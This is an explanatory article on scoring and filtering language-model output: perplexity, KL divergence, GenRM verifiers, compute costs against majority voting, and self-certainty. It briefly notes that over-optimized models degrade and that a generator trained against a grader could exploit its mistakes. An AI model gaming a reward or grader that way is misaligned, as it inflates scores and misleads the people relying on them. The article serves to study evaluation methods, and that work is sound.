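# Generative Verifiers and KL-Divergence Scores for Filtering and Repairing Language-Model Output

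## Scoring a model's text and acting on the score

Large language models can produce text that is incorrect, irrelevant or incoherent, so developers often add a program that scores each output and handles it according to the score. Some scores come from asking a language model whether the text is good. Others are calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the words, without asking it about quality. No established method combines the two approaches.

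A language model, called the generator, writes a text. A scoring procedure grades it, and the system compares the grade with a threshold. If the text passes, the system keeps it. If not, the system can discard it and return nothing, sample a new text for the same prompt (regeneration), or have a model rewrite the existing one, usually guided by some criticism (repair). The new text can then go through the same check.

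A hospital in Dresden used such a loop in AI-INFOCARE, a randomized trial with results published in October 2026. The generator, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, turned neurosurgery patients' medical documents into plain German. Four language models from a different model family scored each summary from 0 to 10, and a summary that scored below 7 had to be regenerated. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Polanski, 2025) describes the trial's human check, in which a reviewer, typically a physician, compares each summary with its source using a 12-item checklist and repairs any errors by hand.

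### Token probabilities and perplexity

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the system picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

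$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The product becomes tiny for any text of normal length, so programs add logarithms instead. The sum $\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the log-likelihood of the text. It still falls with every added token, and a long text would always look worse than a short one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) gives two equivalent forms:

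$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = P(x)^{-1/T} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the text's likelihood is their product, 0.1, and its perplexity is $0.1^{-1/3}$, or about 2.15. The model's average uncertainty was about the same as for a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text the model predicts with certainty. If the same three probabilities occur twice in a row, the likelihood drops to 0.01 but the perplexity stays at 2.15.

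Because perplexity averages over tokens, one surprising word can dominate the score of a short sentence but barely change the score of a long document, even if that word makes the document wrong. Lowering the middle probability in the three-token text from 0.25 to 0.01 raises the perplexity to 6.3. In a text of 1,000 tokens, where 999 have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.001, the perplexity is 1.017, compared with 1.010 if all the tokens had probability 0.99.

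Perplexity also depends on which model scores the text. The generator can score its own output, or a second model can score it, and the two values will generally differ.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text. Entropy takes in the whole distribution at one position, including the tokens that the system did not pick:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

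Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when every token is equally likely. With a two-token vocabulary, the distribution (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.693, using natural logarithms.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another over the same tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

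It is zero when the two are identical. Let P be (0.9, 0.1) and Q be (0.5, 0.5). Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

The results differ because the distribution named first supplies the weights. P and Q disagree most about the second token, by a factor of five. That token has a weight of only 0.1 in the first sum and 0.5 in the second. Researchers often say "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a true distance. A KL score reported without the order of the two distributions is therefore only half defined. (Self-certainty, a measure of a generator's confidence, puts the even distribution first, as in the second calculation.)

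Perplexity and KL divergence are connected. If tokens come from a distribution P and a model with distribution Q scores them, the expected negative log-probability per token is $H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$. In the example, that is 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693. Lambert uses the same decomposition to show that ordinary fine-tuning on example texts minimizes a KL divergence. When grading, a text can have high perplexity because it comes from a varied source whose next word is always hard to guess, or because the scoring model matches that source poorly, and neither is necessarily a defect in the text.

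### KL as a score and KL as a penalty

KL divergence has another job in language-model research, one that readers easily mistake for grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to write answers that earn a high reward, typically from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and too much optimization against it spoils the output. Lambert lists the symptoms, among them repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer. Most implementations therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

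$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, $r_\theta$ the original reward and λ the weight of the penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often the version from an earlier stage. Training programs usually estimate the divergence from samples. The model in training writes an answer, both models compute its log-probability, and the program takes the difference. If the log-probability is −40 under the model in training and −55 under the reference model, the estimate is 15, and with λ at 0.02 the reward falls by 0.3.

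The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters here too. If the model being trained comes first, the penalty is large when it assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model comes first, the penalty is large when the model being trained assigns low probability to text that is likely under the reference model.

The penalty does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a true answer and a false one with the same two log-probabilities incur the same penalty. The penalty also changes the model's weights during training, whereas a divergence score in the generate-and-check loop leaves the generator unchanged and is used to decide what happens to one text.

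### Judges, verifiers and their errors

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to assess a text, usually without training it for that task. A generative verifier is trained for the task and gives its verdict in words, often after writing out its reasoning. Either model can return a rating, or the system can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" as the score.

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs for the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. In a worked example of Lambert's, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-N returns the first. Four answers to another prompt score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so it returns the last. Best-of-N always returns an output, even when all N are poor. With an added threshold of 0.65, the system would keep the answer that scored 0.7 and reject the one that scored 0.6.

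Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no score. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) describes it as a remedy for the randomness of model output, but one that multiplies the number of model calls. It suits tasks where different samples can give the same answer, such as arithmetic, and is of little use for essays.

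With any score, a threshold can lead the system to keep a bad output, called a false accept, or flag a good one, called a false reject. Suppose a verifier gives three good outputs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the bad output at 0.6 and flags the good one at 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.65 fixes only the false accept, and lowering it to 0.3 fixes only the false reject. No threshold sorts all five correctly, so the designer has to decide which error is worse.

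AUROC measures how well a score ranks outputs, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. The five outputs form six good-bad pairs, and the score orders five of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Calibration measures how closely a score, read as a probability, matches how often outputs with that score are good. For example, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 should be good. A score can have one property without the other. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 would then reject every output. Perplexity is not a probability of being right, so it must be converted into one before its calibration can be assessed.

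### Quality and predictability

The developer can choose which question about quality a verifier or judge answers. Rudd and colleagues give the example of a request for a short summary of the Apollo 11 mission. The candidate answers include a correct paraphrase, an incomplete sentence, a version in which the astronauts land on Mars, and an irrelevant passage about aircraft design. A properly functioning judge would rank them in that order if asked about factual accuracy, but might rate them all highly if asked about fluency. The verdict can still be wrong because judges have biases, such as favoring longer answers.

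Perplexity does not let the user choose a question in this way. It measures how predictable a text is, so it reflects quality only to the extent that good texts are also predictable. The passage about aircraft design is grammatical and plausible, and Rudd and colleagues observe that the model that wrote it might well give it a low perplexity. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the same point with a message about the weather that arrives as "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". Perplexity can catch a garbled version of the message, which would score high, but it can miss the fluent sentence about the dog. Both examples are illustrations without measurements.

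*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B to measure the perplexity of a handful of generated continuations. A text made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities. A short, well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest, much as the three-token arithmetic would predict. The sample is too small to show how often this happens. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examined a broader set of generated texts, on a range of scientific topics, and found no correlation between perplexity and FactScore, which estimates the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training record, often had lower average perplexity than a model fine-tuned without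 it, but that model had higher FactScores.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap cannot close entirely. The proof concerns the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s, and it applies to Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with a common type of position encoding. If such a model copies one sufficiently long string correctly and confidently, there must be another string that it fails to copy, even though the correct copy of that string has almost as low a perplexity. In experiments with a small purpose-trained model and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the first string was all 0s and the second was all 0s with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisier but followed the same trend.

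These perplexities are for the correct copy, but a filter scores what the model wrote. A further result in the same work is that when the model is confident enough and the string is long enough, it will most likely respond to the second string by writing out the first. The wrong copy then has a high probability, so a filter that keeps low-perplexity text would keep it.

The same problem can occur without long averages. Veličković and colleagues also analyze yes-or-no questions, where each answer is a single prediction and the model always has the same confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.84 on the correct answers. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53. The more accurate model gets the worse score because it is highly confident even when it is wrong.

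How well a confidence score indicates correctness thus depends on the model's calibration, and the earlier research they review is divided on how well calibrated models are. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, while Kadavath and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models are generally well calibrated.

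## GenRM: the probability of the word Yes as a score

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) introduced GenRM, a language model trained to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about a proposed solution. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the solution's score. GenRM combines two earlier methods. One trains a classifier on correct and incorrect solutions, and the other asks an ordinary model for the probability that an answer is true.

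### Classifier-style verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems, and used it to train OpenAI GPT-3 models. They fine-tuned a generator on the problems, stopping early so that its solutions stayed varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each was labeled correct if it reached the known final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

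This kind of verifier, also known as a discriminative verifier, produces a number instead of text. It reads a problem x and a solution y and computes a raw value, or logit, for one special token that has no other use. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the sigmoid function turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_{\mathrm{cls}}).$$

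A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[\log r_\theta(x, y^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}\big[\log\big(1 - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is a correct solution and $y^-$ an incorrect one. A correct solution with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. An incorrect solution with the same score adds 2.3.

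With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one. But the verifier's training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy also rose only up to about 400 candidate solutions, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suggested that the verifier may rely more on coarse cues than on a thorough check.

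### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a score without training a verifier. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the first option. They tested this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, GSM8K and programming tasks.

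With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved AUROC less than calibration. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped with short answers, but helped less with code and full math solutions.

For the largest models, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, so even this simple filter was useful. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

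### GenRM's direct form

GenRM keeps the question and adds training. Each training text contains a problem, a solution and the instruction I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The model learns to predict that last word in the same way that it learns to predict any other token. Afterwards its score for a solution is

$$r_{\mathrm{Direct}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

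The probability of "Yes" carries more information than the word itself. If a model would say "Yes" to two solutions, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, the word alone can't rank one above the other. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) measured the difference in image generation, where a verifier picked the best of several images. Scoring by the verdict's probability instead of the verdict alone raised accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, from 74.7% to 80.5% in the paper's main system and by 2.5 to 3.5 points with two other verifiers.

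Because the verdict is ordinary text, the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained on both tasks with a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GenRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{verify}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{correct}}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, the negative log-probability of the target text. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{verify}}$ holds the verification examples, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{correct}}$ holds correct solutions. The weight on solution writing, λ, was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for tasks on lists of words. Adding some solution writing improved verification on every task, but too much made it worse. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that their classifier improved when it was also trained to predict the text of solutions.

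The direct form scored about the same as the classifier or slightly better. The gains were larger when the model wrote out a check before giving its verdict.

### Reasoning first, then averaging

In the reasoning version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), the prompt adds "Let's verify step by step." The model writes a rationale v that goes through the solution, then answers the Yes/No question. The score is the probability of "Yes" given the problem, the solution and the rationale.

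The model samples its rationale, so a second run can produce a different one and a different score. GenRM-CoT therefore writes K rationales for the same solution and averages:

$$r_{\mathrm{MajV@}K}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\mathrm{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I\big).$$

$I_{\mathrm{CoT}}$ is the added instruction, and K was 32 in most experiments. If four rationales led to scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03, the average would be 0.715, so the one low score would reduce the result without determining it. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but unlike self-consistency, it averages several scores for one solution.

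### Where the training rationales came from

Training GenRM-CoT requires rationales. For the word-list tasks, a program generated them without errors. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking the model to check a solution and keeping the rationale if its verdict matched the known label often left poor rationales. A guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so a rationale with worthless reasoning can easily pass this filter.

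They improved the rationales by putting a reference solution into the prompt, under the heading "Expected Answer", and telling the model to use it to find any wrong step. Any model-written solution with the correct final answer could serve as the reference. Two filters followed:

- The first kept a rationale only if its verdict matched the label.
- The second kept a solution's rationales only if more than half of all those written for it agreed with the label. If six of eight rationales find fault with a solution labeled correct, the label itself may be wrong.

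The second filter was needed because the program that checks final answers can reject correct answers, and a flawed solution can reach the right number.

GenRM-CoT had no access to the reference solutions in training or testing. Its rationales still contain lines that begin "Expected Answer", apparently copied from the format of the training data, and the model has to fill in the answer itself.

### Three wrong solutions and their scores

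In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a 60-dollar cable package with Netflix, at 10 dollars a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off when bought together. The proposed solution applies the discount to a single 10-dollar subscription, which gives 8 dollars for the pair and a saving of 42 dollars. The pair should cost 16 dollars, so the correct saving is 34 dollars. The classifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated the correct price for the pair and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

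The second problem, from the MATH set of high-school competition problems, asks for the equation of a line. The solution correctly reaches $y = -1 + \frac{3}{2}(x - 8)$, but simplifies this to $\frac{3}{2}x - \frac{23}{2}$ instead of $\frac{3}{2}x - 13$. The classifier gave this wrong solution 0.827, and GenRM-CoT gave it 0.438. GenRM-CoT's score is clearly better for ranking, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the solution would only just fail. Fourteen confident "Yes" verdicts and eighteen confident "No" verdicts would average 0.4375, so three more mistaken checks could have been enough to let it through.

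GenRM was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, but only about 28% of the generator's solutions to MATH problems were correct, so a score of 0.438 also shouldn't be read as a 44% chance of being correct. If the score were perfectly calibrated on the even mix, and only the proportion of correct solutions changed, then by Bayes' rule 0.438 would mean a probability of about 0.23 on MATH and about 0.68 on GSM8K, where 73% of solutions were correct. The order of the candidates for a single problem would stay the same, but a fixed cut-off would correspond to a different probability of being correct on each test.

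A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty check. In a third problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the solution gives her editing time as 12% of the total instead of 20%. GenRM-CoT scored the solution 0.2498, while the classifier scored it 0.8414. But GenRM-CoT's rationale also marks the step before the error as incorrect, although that step adds up the hours correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose all three problems to illustrate errors that the classifier missed, so the examples do not show how often either verifier fails.

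### Results on math and word lists

The main experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best. They compared best-of-N selection by GenRM-CoT with the accuracy of a single solution:

- On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the verifier was a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model of 9 billion parameters.
- On MATH, it rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions per problem, although the verifier had trained only on the much easier GSM8K.
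- On two word-list tasks, it rose from 5% to 45.3% on average. One task was to sort words and the other was to join their last letters. The verifier had trained on lists of two to four words, and the tests used longer ones.

These gains come partly from using any verifier at all and partly from using this one. Tests on math questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, separate the two effects. The verifiers had again been trained only on grade-school problems.

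| MMLU subject | Single solution | Classifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The classifier already provided most of the improvement. The written check added between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and more on the harder subjects. On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, used as a judge without training as a verifier, did worse than the smaller trained Gemma verifiers with the same number of rationales.

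Zhang and colleagues compared GenRM's Yes-probability with a score computed from the solution's own tokens. They trained a model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the correct solution more probable relative to the incorrect one. They then scored each solution by its total log-probability under that model, with higher being better. GenRM selected better solutions than this DPO score did. Subtracting the log-probability under a reference model, the same difference that training programs use to estimate a KL penalty, made the DPO score perform worse.

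### The cost against majority voting

With 32 rationales for each of 16 solutions, GenRM-CoT writes 512 rationales to answer one GSM8K question. A comparison at equal numbers of solutions leaves out this cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted it, using

$$C(S, V) = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of rationales per solution, and λ the length of a rationale relative to a solution. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the joint loss.) Their trained verifiers had λ = 2. One solution with 32 rationales therefore costs 65 units, and the same budget would pay for a majority vote among 65 solutions.

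On MATH, a verifier trained from Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much compute. Beating majority voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. In the work's summary, the compute needed to match majority voting is "up to 8×", but some of the other experiments needed more.

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute to match majority voting | Compute for a gain |
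|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH | 16× | 256× for nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

AIME is a harder high-school competition. The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so the 1.7% gain amounts to about two problems. The exact factors are uncertain, but in every experiment majority voting did better than verification on small compute budgets and worse on large ones. In the main MATH experiment, it made sense to use more compute for checking only after majority voting stopped improving, at around 128 solutions.

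### Replies to the cost objection

Part of the reply comes from the same experiments, in which verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that only a few solutions reach, which a majority vote cannot do. Trained verifiers also needed up to 16 times less compute than prompted ones to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget $C$. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of rationales for each solution as $C^{0.39}$, so ten times the compute should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

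Another option is to return to a classifier. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. It scores each solution in a single pass, without generating any text. Checking 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took only 2% as much compute as generating them. A single pass with Heimdall, a generative verifier, took over 50% more compute than generating them.

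The low-compute classifier worked poorly by itself. On AIME 2025, the generator solved 51.9% of problems with one solution and 66.6% with a majority vote among 32. Choosing the solution with the highest classifier score (best-of-32) reached only 60.8%, because a few wrong solutions scored very high. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total, reached 68.8%. For example, if one answer has three solutions scoring 0.5 and another has a single solution scoring 0.9, weighted voting picks the first answer and best-of-N picks the second. A variant that penalizes answers with little support reached 69.1%. Both voting methods beat generative verification at modest compute budgets. Generative verification did better only when the budget was large enough that extra solutions had stopped helping.

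*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) separates scoring, which takes little compute, from the final check, which takes much more. It defines $h_x^*(r)$ as the probability that a candidate with score r will pass the final check. A system with access to this function could judge which candidates are worth checking.

The objection applies only where voting is possible, which excludes essays and summaries. Singhi and colleagues also assumed that the model checking the solutions is the same size as the one writing them, and a smaller verifier would use less compute.

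### The Yes-probability as a training reward

The probability of Yes can also serve as the reward for training a generator. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) used it this way on exam questions in math and in at least 48 college subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Simple rules can check single-number answers, but only 60.3% of the math questions and 45.4% of the others had such answers.

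Their verifier sees the question, the last step of the generator's response and an expert's reference answer. It replies "YES" or "NO" with no reasoning. Writing these verdicts as 1 and 0, the soft reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, a, y^T) & \text{if the verdict is 1,} \\ 1 - \pi_\phi(0 \mid x, a, y^T) & \text{if the verdict is 0,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier, a the reference answer and $y^T$ the last step. A "NO" with probability 0.7 earns 0.3, while a binary reward would give 0. Since the verifier has the reference answer, it has an easier job than GenRM: it checks whether two answers agree, and does not have to find an error unaided.

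To make the verifier, Su and colleagues collected 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. They then trained generators with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. On the multi-subject questions, generators trained with the soft reward scored 31.2% with REINFORCE and 30.0% with RLOO, compared with 27.3% and 28.1% for the binary reward. With REINFORCE++, the scores were nearly equal, at 29.0% for the soft reward and 29.1% for the binary one. In math, the soft reward didn't improve results with any of the algorithms. They suggest that math answers are so easy to match that the verifier is almost certain every time, which makes the soft and binary rewards nearly the same.

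Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests, so a generator that learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored higher than it deserved. Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes this less of a worry. Training also subtracted a KL penalty, weighted by 0.01, from the reward.

Such rewards have worked less well in other training setups. *R3* (2025) used generative reward models, its term for models that grade in words, and generally got stronger and more stable results from DPO than from GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. It attributes this to poorly calibrated rewards. DPO uses only which of two answers is better, whereas GRPO also uses how much better it is.

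### Trained verifiers in 2026

Trained verifiers are now used to compare texts by preference as well as to check whether answers are right. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) introduced a separate method, also called GenRM, that outperformed standard reward models on kinds of tasks that were not in its training data.

However, a more accurate verifier does not always train better models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained verifiers with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. At every size, verifiers that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered immediately. The researchers then used the verifiers to train models to write stories. A model wrote two stories, the verifier picked one, and DPO moved the model toward that choice. In seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained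 with the verifiers that answered immediately wrote better stories.

When the verifier and writer each had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the non-reasoning verifier peaked at an Elo rating of 961. (Elo ratings, as in chess, are calculated from the results of pairwise contests.) The writer trained with the reasoning verifier peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued.

The verifiers that answered without reasoning came out ahead, but they were also trained differently from the ones that reasoned, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The result also depends on the evaluator that decided the contests, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with 79% of the votes held back for testing and, like the winning verifiers, answered without reasoning. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

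The case for training a verifier at all has also become weaker as general models have improved. *STEC* (2026) lists several methods that use existing models as verifiers to avoid the cost of training one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, prompt an untrained model to rate an attempt on a scale and average over the probabilities of all the possible ratings:

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p_\theta(v_g)\,\phi(v_g).$$

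Here $v_g$ is one of G ratings and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. If a model assigns probability 0.6 to a rating of 5 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, the score is 4.6. With only two ratings, "No" worth 0 and "Yes" worth 1, the score is the probability of "Yes". The full method also averages over repeated runs and several criteria.

In one test, two AI agents had tried to speed up a database query, and only one had checked its result properly. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale rated them equally in 88 of 100 runs and put the correct attempt ahead in the other 12. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have put the correct attempt ahead about 56 times. Averaging the ratings on the same scale, weighted by their probabilities, did so 69 times. With a 20-point scale, the weighted average put the correct attempt ahead 77 times and the wrong one ahead 23 times, with no ties.

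Kwok and colleagues used the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. In judging videos of robots, their untrained model picked the better attempt 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best verifier trained on robot data. However, the untrained model was much larger, with 35 billion parameters to the trained verifier's 8 billion. Probability averaging also improved the trained verifier, cutting its average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72.

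The robot tests also showed a weakness in using the plain probability of "Yes" as a score. A rival method, TOPReward, scores progress by the probability of "True". Its score tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately, even in attempts that later failed, and after that it could not register further progress or setbacks.

*LongRM* (2025) reports that generative reward models that do well on short texts often fail on long ones. Scores for agents' work can also be very close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined scores from Kwok and colleagues' method on 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The median score gap was 0.049, and in 14 tasks it was below 0.02. Such gaps can still be enough to rank attempts at the same task, but they leave little room for error in a fixed cut-off.

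## Self-certainty and DeepConf: how sharply a model predicts its own words

A verifier has to process each output again, and a generative verifier also has to generate more text. A confidence score takalmost no extra compute because it uses the next-token probabilities the generator has already produced. A prediction is sharp if nearly all the probability is on one token. Self-certainty and DeepConf both turn this sharpness into a score for the whole text, where a high score means the model is confident.

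### Calculating self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each prediction lies from a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability, and average over the text:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big).$$

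Here n is the number of tokens in the text, V the size of the vocabulary and $p_i(j)$ the probability of token j at position i. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The uniform distribution gives each 0.25, so the value at this position is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\log\frac{0.25}{0.7} + 3\log\frac{0.25}{0.1}\right) \approx 0.43.$$

A completely even prediction would score 0. The value stays at 0.43 whichever of the four tokens the system picks, but the perplexity would change.

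The order of the two distributions matters a great deal here. With the prediction first, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(p),$$

a constant minus the entropy, so ranking texts by it is the same as ranking them by low entropy. The next table compares the two orders for three predictions that all give the top token 0.7.

| Prediction | Uniform first (self-certainty) | Prediction first |
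|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.7, 0.29998, 0.00001, 0.00001 | 4.76 | 0.78 |

Between the second and third rows, two tokens that were already very unlikely become a hundred times less likely. Self-certainty nearly doubles, because it gives every token the same weight, 1/V, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. If the prediction comes first in the KL divergence, each token is weighted by its predicted probability, so those two tokens barely affect the result. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and at most positions nearly all of them are very unlikely, so self-certainty largely measures how little probability the model gives to the tokens it doesn't write.

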